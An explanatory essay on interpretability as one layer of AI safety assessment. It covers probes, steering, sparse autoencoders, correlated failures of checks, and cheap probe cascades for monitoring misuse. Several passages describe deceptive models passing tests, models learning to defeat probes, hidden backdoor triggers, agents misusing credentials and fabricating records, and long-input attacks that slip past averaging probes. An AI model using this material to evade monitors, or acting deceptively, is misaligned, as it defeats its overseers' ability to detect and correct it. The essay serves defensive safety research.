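# Interpretability as one part of AI safety assessment, and how to value partial progress

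## What interpretability is and what it is combined with

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what a model does by examining its internal workings. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers build such a model by setting up a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers arranged in layers, and running a training process that changes the numbers until the network produces good text. Nobody writes out the rules the model follows, and its developers cannot tell from the numbers why it works. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say at a precise level why it chose one word over another, or why it made a mistake.

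A developer has to judge whether a model will lie or help someone build a weapon. The obvious method is to watch what the model does, but a deceptive model may behave well while people are watching. Amodei compares this method to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where the answer may be informative but is not enough to rely on. Interpretability adds evidence from inside the model, which seems harder to fake.

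### Activations, features and the tools that read them

A language model handles text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word, and passes every piece through many layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each piece, called an activation, which has thousands of numbers in a large model. The activation comes to reflect the preceding words as well as the word itself, so "bank" has a different activation in "the river bank" than in "the savings bank".

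Each position in the list is a neuron, and researchers at first looked for neurons that stood for one thing each. Some do, such as a neuron in image-recognition models that responds to cars, partly by detecting wheels underneath. Many others respond to unrelated things. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (October 2026) describes an often-cited neuron that responds to both the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to store than it has neurons, so each concept is stored in a combination of neurons, and these combinations overlap. Researchers call such a combination a feature. Anthropic found one in a language model that stood for genres of music that express discontent.

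Geometrically, an activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a feature is a direction in that space. The main interpretability tools all work with these directions.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as harmful intent. To build one, researchers collect activations from harmful and harmless requests and fit a weight for each number in the activation. For a new activation *a*, the probe computes *w·a + b* by multiplying each number by its weight, summing the results and adding a constant. It raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. For example, if an activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 3), with weights (0.5, 1, 1) and a constant of zero, the total would be 1 − 1 + 3 = 3, and a threshold of 2 would trigger the alarm. This arithmetic takes almost no compute compared with running the model. However, probes find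 correlations, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes from the variables that cause behaviour. If all the harmful requests in the training set happened to be rude, the probe may have learned to detect rudeness.

Steering changes an activation instead of just reading it. Researchers choose a direction *v* and replace the activation *a* with *a + cv*, where *c* sets the strength and a negative value suppresses the concept that *v* represents. They can get *v* by running the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and subtracting one activation from the other. Anthropic's best-known demonstration, Golden Gate Claude, was a version of Claude with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge amplified. It brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Because steering changes the activation, it can show that a direction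 affects behaviour, which a probe alone cannot.

Both tools need someone to decide in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a separate small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features, each ideally with one meaning:

*a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ*

Each *d* is a feature's direction and each *f* is the amount of that feature present. The SAE is trained to keep the sum close to the original activation and nearly all the *f* values at zero. The activation for a sentence about fog on the Golden Gate might break down into a large amount of a bridge feature and smaller amounts of features for San Francisco and bad weather, plus a remainder that no feature captures. Researchers then have another AI system examine the text on which each feature is active and propose a label for it. Anthropic extracted more than 30 million features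 from Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, in this way. Amodei estimates that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, so the extracted features would cover about 3% or less of Sonnet's concepts.

Features also affect each other, and a group of features that together carry out a step of reasoning is called a circuit. When Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". When Amodei wrote, researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

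Sharkey and colleagues sort this work into two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. SAEs are one method for this. In concept-based work, researchers start from a human concept and search the network for something that corresponds to it, for example with probes. The difference matters for safety because researchers can train a probe for a failure they have thought of, such as deception, but they will find a failure nobody has imagined only through reverse engineering, if at all.

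### What counts as interpretability

Researchers have not settled on a definition of interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues reserve "mechanistic interpretability" for work on the mechanisms by which a network generalises, and they set a demanding test for understanding: the knowledge must let someone predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), uses a broader definition built from two yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the method uses the model's internals, meaning its trained numbers or its activations. The second is whether the purpose is to understand or explain behaviour. The answers give four boxes, shown here with an example in each.

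| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| White-box methods (use the internals) | Mechanistic interpretability: tracing the Dallas circuit | "Model internals": a probe that flags misuse; steering to change conduct |
| Black-box methods (use only inputs and outputs) | Black-box interpretability: reading a model's written reasoning to find out why it acted | Standard machine learning: training a model on better examples |

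Reading a model's written reasoning is a black-box method, because the reasoning counts as output. A prefill attack is also a black-box method. In this attack, a tester forces the model to begin its reply with words such as "My secret plan is" and lets it continue.

Much of the safety work with internals falls in the upper right-hand box. For example, a company that runs a probe on its traffic wants an alarm, and may learn little about how the model works. But the same people tend to do both kinds of work with the same tools, and both bear on what internal access adds to a safety assessment. From here on, "interpretability" on its own therefore means the whole white-box row, and "mechanistic interpretability" keeps its narrower sense.

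### The other methods

Developers have several other ways to make a model safe or to check that it is, and most of them leave the internals alone.

Behavioural tests give a model a fixed set of tasks and score what it does. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists tests of whether an agent gets round an explicit denial of permission, conceals the obstacles that stopped it from finishing a job, or takes destructive actions in a realistic workplace. Fixed tests are good for comparing models, but they cover only the failures someone thought to test for. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also makes their results less reliable.

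Red-teaming is less scripted. People or AI systems try to make the model misbehave and adapt their approach as they go. OpenAI gives auditor agents a large computing budget for this and lets them change the task and the environment between attempts. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials to complete a task and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, usually with a second model as the reader. It is convenient and often revealing, but it works only if the model does its important thinking in writing. This assumption is becoming less safe. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for Anthropic's interpretability team, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning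 into words. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Safety training changes the model. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes it as developing methods, environments and datasets that make Claude helpful, harmless and honest. The checks above are then needed to establish whether the training worked.

To guard against misuse, developers assume that a capable model could do damage in the wrong hands. They use classifiers to block dangerous requests, limit who may use the model without those classifiers, and pay outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. Developers also red-team the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company built an automated attacker and tested it against its biological-weapons classifiers, where it matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. The attacker took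 one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks to months.

### Evaluation and monitoring

Developers can check a model's safety through evaluation or monitoring. Evaluation means testing a model at length, typically before release. It can be slow and expensive because developers do it a limited number of times per model. Monitoring runs continuously while people or agents use the model. It has to be cheap, because a monitor that costs as much to run as the model doubles the cost of every request.

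Interpretability can contribute to both monitoring and evaluation. Probes suit monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system with activation probes in its first layer, followed by an AI reviewer, AI investigators and human responders. Diario TI's *OpenAI* report explains that the system uses little computing power at the start and more at later stages. Slower techniques such as SAEs and circuit tracing are better suited to evaluation. Anthropic now calls interpretability an important part of how it assesses alignment, and says that all of its recent system cards, the documents that accompany new models, include interpretability evidence.

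How well these methods work depends on the model as well as the tools. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term "monitorability" for how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. If written reasoning becomes less useful for monitoring, assessors will have to rely more on evidence from the model's internals, whether or not that evidence is reliable enough by then.

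### The dispute over reliability

Amodei's 2025 essay is the best-known case for expecting a great deal from interpretability. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users trick a model past its safeguards. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan again to see whether the change was working, as doctors do when treating a patient. Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, even for very advanced AI. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He worried that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready.

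In May 2025, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued instead that current lines of research will not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), whether the methods look inside the model or only at its behaviour. By high reliability he meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome, though he said the exact figure was not key to his argument. He had once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to such reliability, and even the only one. He came to think that people who held this view were right about the flaws of behavioural tests but underestimated the flaws of interpretability tools, which also miss things and cannot readily prove that deception is absent.

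He wanted interpretability work to continue as part of a strategy of defence in depth, which uses several imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. It could be worth including even if it never helped with superintelligence, because the powerful systems that come first may also be dangerous and should be easier to check. Even for those systems, it was probably not his first choice, since he thought chain-of-thought monitoring offered easier gains.

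Nanda first presented his argument as a refutation of the claim that interpretability is the only reliable path to detecting deception in advanced AI. After reading Amodei's essay more closely, he acknowledged that it does not explicitly say this, and he changed the framing but stood by the substance. Amodei had described the scan as something to use alongside other techniques for training and aligning models.

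The two therefore disagree less than the exchange first suggested. A tool that found nine in ten problems would arguably meet Anthropic's 2027 goal but fall far short of Nanda's rough standard, which tolerates one failure in a thousand. Both could be right about the near term. Their long-term disagreement is about whether current research will lead to a dependable scan of very advanced AI, or whether that needs a breakthrough nobody can plan for. Nanda allowed for one large exception, which is that AI systems doing vast amounts of research might find methods he could not foresee. This exception matters more now than it did in 2025. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI's growing ability to build its successors has sped up progress drastically since about the summer. He fears that the same process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results, and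 he wants developers to slow down. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, the time gained would go to interpretability, alignment, testing and day-to-day operations.

Both companies have moved towards the portfolio view in practice. Nanda's team has dropped complete reverse engineering as its main aim, and Lindsey reports that over the past year Anthropic's team has shifted from pursuing full understanding over the long term to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The goals Anthropic published in October 2026 include none for interpretability and do not repeat the 2027 target. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists the ability to look inside a model, careful training and developers' willingness to hold a model back among the things that decide whether people lose control of it.

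Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, still holds the more ambitious hope. In October 2026 he argued that networks look opaque mainly because researchers have had bad tools and too little imagination. He reinterpreted the fox-and-car neuron as a detector of pointed things, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a snail's shell. In 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda replied that understanding some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture. For example, the detector of pointed things might still contribute to a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks.

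## How much an imperfect check adds to the others

Nanda argued that interpretability belongs in the portfolio even if it does not outperform the other methods. In his view, an internal check that misses many problems still adds value if it carries some signal and is decorrelated from the other checks, meaning that its misses do not tend to coincide with theirs. Decorrelation matters more than how accurate the check is by itself.

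### The Swiss cheese model

Nanda called interpretability a layer of Swiss cheese, an image from accident research. The best-known version comes from the psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*. A hospital or power station has many layers of defence, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained staff and written procedures. Each layer has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, but these holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one layer rarely causes harm. An accident happens when the holes in many layers line up for a moment and a hazard passes through all of them.

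*Swiss Cheese Model*, a page from AHRQ, the US government's patient-safety agency, applies this to surgery on the wrong part of the body. Hospitals have conventions for marking left and right on scans, the surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient, and the team checks the record and the mark again in the operating room. In an emergency, staff may bypass all three.

The model grew out of nuclear engineering, where defence in depth was already standard practice. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces it to an evening in 1987 when Reason and an engineer, John Wreathall, drew overlapping planes with holes in them on a paper napkin in a pub. The paper also collects objections to the model. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who had tested a similar assumption in the 1980s, complained that it treats the barriers as independent. This complaint applies less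 to Reason's text than to his picture, because the text describes "latent conditions", which are decisions by designers and managers that leave staff short of time or leave a plant with alarms nobody trusts. One such decision could open holes in several barriers at once.

A different limit of the Swiss cheese model matters more for AI. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, points out that it draws attention to randomness and away from deliberate action. This is mostly fair in medicine, where hazards pass through the holes by chance, but a deceptive AI model might search for them.

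### One case worked through

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is misaligned in some hidden way. (All figures here are invented.) The developer's behavioural tests catch 70% of misaligned models and pass 95% of aligned ones. If the new model passes, how likely is it that the model is still misaligned?

Bayes' rule gives the answer most simply in terms of odds, which are the chance that the model is bad divided by the chance that it is good:

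*odds after a pass = odds before × (share of bad models that pass ÷ share of good models that pass)*

The odds before testing are 10 to 90, or 0.111. The fraction in brackets is 0.30 ÷ 0.95, or 0.316. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.035, or a probability of 3.4%. Of 2,000 hypothetical models, 200 are bad and 1,800 are good. If 60 of the bad models and 1,710 of the good ones pass the tests, then 60 of the 1,770 that pass are bad, which is also 3.4%.

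The developer then adds an internal check, such as a deception probe, that catches only 50% of bad models and passes 90% of good ones, both worse than the behavioural tests. If the two checks miss bad models independently, the internal check catches half of the 60 bad models that passed the behavioural tests, leaving 30. It also passes 1,539 of the 1,710 good models. The chance that a model passing both checks is bad is now 30 out of 1,569, or 1.9%. The internal check has therefore removed nearly half of the remaining risk, as Nanda's argument would suggest.

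But suppose the internal check catches only 10% of the bad models that get past the behavioural tests. Then 54 of those 60 remain among the 1,593 models that pass both, and the risk is still 3.4%, so the developer has learned nothing from a model passing the internal check as well. The internal check still catches 100 of the 200 bad models, as before, but the behavioural tests had already caught 94 of those 100.

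So the value of the internal check depends on its conditional miss rate, the share of bad models it misses among those the other checks missed. The table shows how the remaining risk changes with this rate. An internal check that catches half of all bad models and passes 90% of good ones could have any of the rates in the table.

| Conditional miss rate of the internal check | Bad models left, out of 60 | Chance that a model passing both checks is bad |
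|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 25% | 15 | 1.0% |
| 50% (independent misses) | 30 | 1.9% |
| 75% | 45 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 54 | 3.4% |
| 100% | 60 | 3.8% |

The break-even point is 90% because good models pass the internal check 90% of the time. If bad models that reach the check pass at the same rate, a pass carries no information. If they always pass, the risk rises slightly, because the check removes some good models and no bad ones.

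A developer choosing between two internal checks might therefore be right to take the one with the lower overall catch rate. Suppose one probe catches only 20% of bad models overall but 30 of the 60 that got past the behavioural tests, while another catches 50% overall but only 6 of those 60. If both have the same false alarm rate, the first would bring the risk down to 1.9%, while the second would leave it at 3.4%.

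Alarms from such a check are weak evidence too. Bad models set it off five times as often as good ones (50% against 10%). For a model that has had no other test, an alarm multiplies the odds of 1 to 9 by five, which raises the probability that the model is bad from 10% to 36%. If the model has already passed the behavioural tests, and misses are independent, an alarm raises the probability from 3.4% to 15%. The developer would have good reason to investigate, but could not conclude that the model was misaligned.

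Stacking weak checks is also a slow way to become very reliable. Cutting a 30% miss rate to 0.1%, Nanda's rough standard for high reliability, would take nine more independent checks that each miss half of what reaches them. Eight would leave a miss rate of 0.12%, and nine would leave 0.06%. False alarms would accumulate too. If each of the nine flags 10% of good models, and these false alarms are also independent, only about 37% of good models would get through everything without an alarm.

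An imperfect check adds less protection when it tends to miss the same problems as the other checks. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together in one case in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together in one case in ten, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

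### Programs that failed together

The classic test of independence comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them all at once and uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, the majority will almost never be wrong. Engineers were relying on related designs by the 1980s. The Airbus A310, for example, used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps.

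In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program they trusted.

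Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times in the million. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Students who had never spoken to each other made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but can fail on a computer that rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The common faults appeared at both universities, and about half of all the faults turned up in more than one program.

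Knight and Leveson offered several possible explanations, including that some parts of any problem are hard for everybody, and that debugging and testing had removed individual slips but left misunderstandings that many people share. If the second explanation is right, AI developers should worry about a similar effect. They fix the problems their checks reveal, so the problems that remain may be the ones that are hard for any check to find.

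Variation in difficulty is enough to produce this pattern, even when two checks have nothing else in common. In the invented example, half of the bad models might be obvious and half subtle. The behavioural tests miss 10% of the obvious ones and 50% of the subtle ones, an average of 30%, as before. The internal check misses 20% of the obvious ones and 80% of the subtle ones, an average of 50%. Within each group the misses are independent, so both checks miss 2% of the obvious models and 40% of the subtle ones, or 21% of all bad models. Multiplying the averages would give only 15%. The conditional miss rate is 21 ÷ 30, or 70%, and a model that passes both checks has a 2.7% chance of being bad instead of 1.9%.

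Checks that complement each other can also do better than independent ones. If models that behave subtly are easier to catch from the inside, the internal check might miss 80% of the obvious group but only 20% of the subtle group. Its conditional miss rate would then fall to 30% and the remaining risk to 1.2%.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) later repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students and had the same main finding. Among 48 programs, two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against about 115 expected by chance.

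Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues had the programs vote in threes, the average number of failures fell by about two-thirds, from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have removed nearly all the failures. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

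### Checks that work in different ways

The programs in these experiments were all written to do the same job. A probe and a behavioural test differ much more from each other, and there is some evidence that this kind of difference helps. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) studied checks that approve or block an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before they take effect. One check was a set of 174 rules that look for dangerous patterns in the text of the action. The others were language models acting as judges.

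Yang ran the judges and the rules on 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. When one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time, nearly five times its overall miss rate. The rules alone missed 13.4%. The rules and one of those judges both missed 1.3%, very close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

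A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it would add to the others. Yang's extra pack of rules about cloud computing cut the rule layer's own miss rate by 20%, but it caught no action that any group of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions on its own, yet it caught a few that the judges had missed.

Yang's result is only partly encouraging for interpretability. Yang detected no dependence between the rules and the judges, but could not establish that they were independent, and nobody in the experiment was trying to evade the checks. The rules also did badly on unfamiliar cases, missing 53% of the dangerous actions in one outside collection. Most importantly, the rules used nothing that a model had computed, whereas a probe depends entirely on the model it monitors. Yang cites an earlier study of a defence against jailbreaks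 (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards), in which every layer was a function of the same target model. The correlations between those layers' failures ranged from 0.30 to 0.75, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means that the layers always fail together.

### Conditions that defeat several techniques at once

Dung and Mai take seven techniques for making AI systems safe and seven conditions that might defeat them, and judge by argument which techniques each condition would affect. One condition is that models start pretending early in training to share their developers' goals. Another is that models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways, for example by learning to behave well only in situations like those in training. Others include sudden jumps in ability and collusion between AI systems.

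Dung and Mai find that learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model share almost all their weak points. All three are easy to add to current training. Their example of an interpretability technique is representation engineering, a family of methods that includes steering a model towards or away from concepts such as honesty. In their table, only early deception and dangerous generalisation make it fail. They conclude that its pattern of failures differs from those of the other techniques and that it belongs in a defence in depth.

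Dung and Mai's table also supports a more pessimistic reading, because both conditions that defeat representation engineering also defeat all three of the cheap training methods. Adding representation engineering would help against several other problems, but it would help least against a model that had learned to deceive early and well, the case that makes many people want to look inside models. Dung and Mai suggest combining it with debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. They think successful debate could expose deception, but dangerous generalisation would still defeat both methods.

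Some of Dung and Mai's verdicts are open to dispute. They expect representation engineering to work on systems of any ability because it detects the circuits that drive behaviour, but Nanda's doubts about superintelligence suggest otherwise. Their analysis, which they call exploratory, covers ways of training models rather than evaluations. A developer can still apply their procedure to checks by listing the conditions under which each check would fail and seeing which conditions appear on more than one list.

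### What could defeat both internal and behavioural checks

The choice of test situations is probably the most important common cause. A probe can read only the activations that a text produces. Suppose a model would misbehave only after seeing a particular phrase or gaining control of a company's servers. If no tester presents that situation, the model will behave well in the behavioural tests, and a probe run during them may also detect nothing. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training could not remove a hidden trigger of this kind. An internal check might still succeed if the model represented its hidden aim during ordinary tasks, but a developer cannot count on that.

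The people who design the checks can also share a blind spot, as Knight and Leveson's students did. Researchers train a probe for deception on the examples of deception they can think of, and they write behavioural tests from much the same ideas. Both checks could miss a form of deception that nobody had imagined.

AI systems increasingly interpret the results of both interpretability work and behavioural tests. One model may label an SAE's features while another grades the test transcripts. If the two are copies of the same model, they are likely to overlook the same things. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises this concern about software that a single AI model writes, defends and tests. It cites a study of twelve models in which a majority vote among five programs achieved less than half of the reliability gain that would have been possible if their errors were independent. Using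 models from different companies may not solve the problem, since Yang found no clear advantage in pairing judges from different vendors.

Reason's concept of latent conditions also applies to AI companies. A launch date that leaves testers three days instead of three weeks will weaken both the behavioural tests and the internal checks, however different their methods are.

Other causes of failure should affect only one of the two checks. Evaluation awareness can spoil a behavioural test, but the model's activations may still show that it has recognised the test. Training can also make behaviour look better than it should, because developers focus on what their models say, and a model can learn to sound friendly and honest whatever else it has learned. This training puts less direct pressure on the activations. That advantage could disappear if developers trained a model until it passed the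 probe, since the model might learn to defeat the probe and keep the bad behaviour.

Internal checks also have their own failures. An SAE may leave out an important concept, or a probe may respond to rudeness instead of harm. Such errors may be common, but they don't help a bad model pass a behavioural test. They should therefore raise the internal check's miss rate without doing much to make its misses coincide with the behavioural ones. A developer who already has good behavioural tests can tolerate these failures more easily than ones that both checks share.

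It is harder to say how much an internal check adds when a model is deliberately deceptive. A model that can recognise a test and adjust its answers may be unable to control its activations, in which case the internal check is still useful. But Nanda concedes that a smart enough model might learn to disguise its internal computations too. The same ability would then defeat both checks, and the conditional miss rate could rise towards 100% for the models that matter most.

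Developers can try to measure the conditional miss rate directly by running both checks on a set of model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, and counting how many get past both. Only the models that get past the first check are informative. If a developer builds 100 model organisms and the behavioural tests miss 30, the estimate is based on just those 30. If the internal check misses 15 of them, the true conditional miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%, which in the invented example means a remaining risk of between 1.2% and 2.6%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training.

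The measurement becomes impractical with a long chain of checks. A developer would need to start with about 85,000 bad models to test the last of the nine further checks on 100 of them, because only about one in 850 would pass all the earlier checks. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that, at very high levels of reliability, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

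## Probes: cheap detectors that run while a model is in use

A probe can be worth running even if it misses a good deal, because it takes almost no compute. In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both published designs for probes on their commercial models. In both designs, the probe screens all traffic and flags a small part for a slower check that takes more compute.

### How a linear probe works

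A developer who wants a probe to detect requests for help with a cyberattack starts by collecting requests and labelling each one harmful or harmless. The harmless set needs to include requests that resemble harmful ones, or the probe may learn to detect any mention of security. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used harmless examples such as a question about how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax worked.

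The developer then runs the model on every example and saves the activations from one layer, often near the middle. The probe computes its weighted sum for each activation, *s = w·a + b*, and turns this score into a probability with the logistic formula:

*p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))*

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 3 gives 95%, and a score of −3 gives 5%. Training fits these probabilities to the labels by adjusting the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The penalty for a harmful example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the probe gave that the request is harmful. This penalty is 0.05 when *p* is 95% and 3.0 when *p* is 5%. For a harmless example, the penalty is −ln(1 − *p*). An optimiser changes *w* and *b* in small steps to lower the total penalty, and the model itself does not change.

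The developer still has to choose a threshold. It could run the probe on 10,000 harmless requests not used in training and set the threshold just below the 100th-highest score, so that the probe flags 1% of them. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but raise more false alarms.

A real request produces an activation for every token (a word or part of a word), so the probe also needs a rule for combining scores. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's probe, which joins the activations from every layer into one long list and scores a reply while the model is still writing it. Their labels apply to whole conversations, but a harmful conversation may open harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that opening as harmless. They therefore average the scores over 16 tokens at a time and give most weight in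 training to the places where the average is highest. The weighting lets the probe treat the opening as harmless, and the averaging prevents a single odd word from setting off an alarm.

Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes the activations they read. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per piece of text. Running the same text through even a small separate model, Gemma 3 4B, takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Some researchers feed SAE features to a probe instead of raw activations, but Google's and Anthropic's systems use the activations directly.

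### What a cascade saves and loses

A cascade runs a cheap check on every request and an expensive check only on the requests that the cheap one flags. Suppose that ten in every million requests are harmful, and that a probe catches 90% of these and flags 1% of the rest. For every million requests, the probe then sends nine harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones to the expensive check, which might be a language model that reads the whole conversation. If the expensive check catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives, the cascade catches 85.5% of all harmful requests. The expensive check runs on only about 1% of the traffic, so it costs about 1% as much as running it on everything.

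The costly check alone would have caught 95%. The cascade catches fewer because requests that the probe doesn't flag never reach the second stage. A developer with more money could instead run both checks on every request and act on an alarm from either. The table compares these arrangements, assuming that the costly check flags 0.1% of harmless requests and that the two checks' errors are independent.

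| Arrangement | Harmful requests caught, out of 10 | False alarms per million requests | Cost, compared with the costly check on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 9.0 | 10,000 | Almost nothing |
| Costly check alone | 9.5 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Cascade | 8.55 | 10 | About 1% |
| Both on everything, either alarm counts | 9.95 | 11,000 | Just over 100% |

The estimate of ten false alarms for the cascade is probably too low, because a harmless request that confuses the probe may well confuse the compute-intensive check too. Overlap in the harmful requests they miss weakens the either-alarm arrangement but helps the cascade, which would catch 90% if the compute-intensive check missed only requests that the probe had also missed.

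The developer can recover most of the lost catches by lowering the probe's threshold. If the probe caught 98% of harmful requests and flagged 5% of harmless ones, the cascade would catch 93.1% of harmful requests with about 5% of the computation needed to run the second stage on every request. The second stage removes most of the extra false alarms, so the probe can be oversensitive.

Anthropic takes advantage of this in a system that guards against jailbreaks meant to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier cascade used a small language model as its first stage, which accounted for about 77% of the total compute because it ran on all the traffic. Replacing it with a probe cut the system's compute to about an eighth of what it had been, and about a fortieth of what running one large classifier on everything would take. For a month starting in December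 2025, Anthropic ran the new system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal.

The probe's score also counts in the second stage. The final score is weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier, so a strong signal from the probe can outweigh a weak one from the classifier. On about 7,000 stored conversations from earlier red-teaming, a probe paired with a language-model classifier missed fewer attacks than two language-model classifiers did. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other, which makes the probe more valuable as an extra check.

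People then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the full system. In about 198,000 attempts they found one serious vulnerability, a rate of 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 per thousand for Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers. One event is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true figure could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand, so the gain in security is less well established than the savings in computation.

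Google's cascade applies two thresholds to the probe's score. Requests that score very low pass, those that score very high trigger an alarm, and only those in between go to a language model. The probe can therefore flag an attack that the language model would have missed. Kramár and colleagues found that sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google drew on these findings for the probes it now runs in public versions of Gemini. OpenAI's internal monitoring system also has probes in its first layer, and it extends the method from users' requests to the model's own conduct.

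### New kinds of input

Kramár and colleagues at Google tested their probes on kinds of input that differed from the training data. The simplest design, which averages scores over the whole input, missed 99% of attacks hidden in long inputs. Suppose someone places a harmful request of 50 tokens inside a codebase of 900,000 tokens, and each harmful token scores 10 while each harmless one scores −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the codebase alone.

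Taking the highest score instead of the average finds the hidden request but causes more false alarms on long inputs. If a harmless stretch of text has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, an input with 900,000 such stretches has about a 59% chance of raising at least one false alarm, assuming the chances are independent. One of Google's probes that relied on maximum scores caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. Google selected a compromise design that takes a weighted average over each run of ten pieces and uses the highest of these averages.

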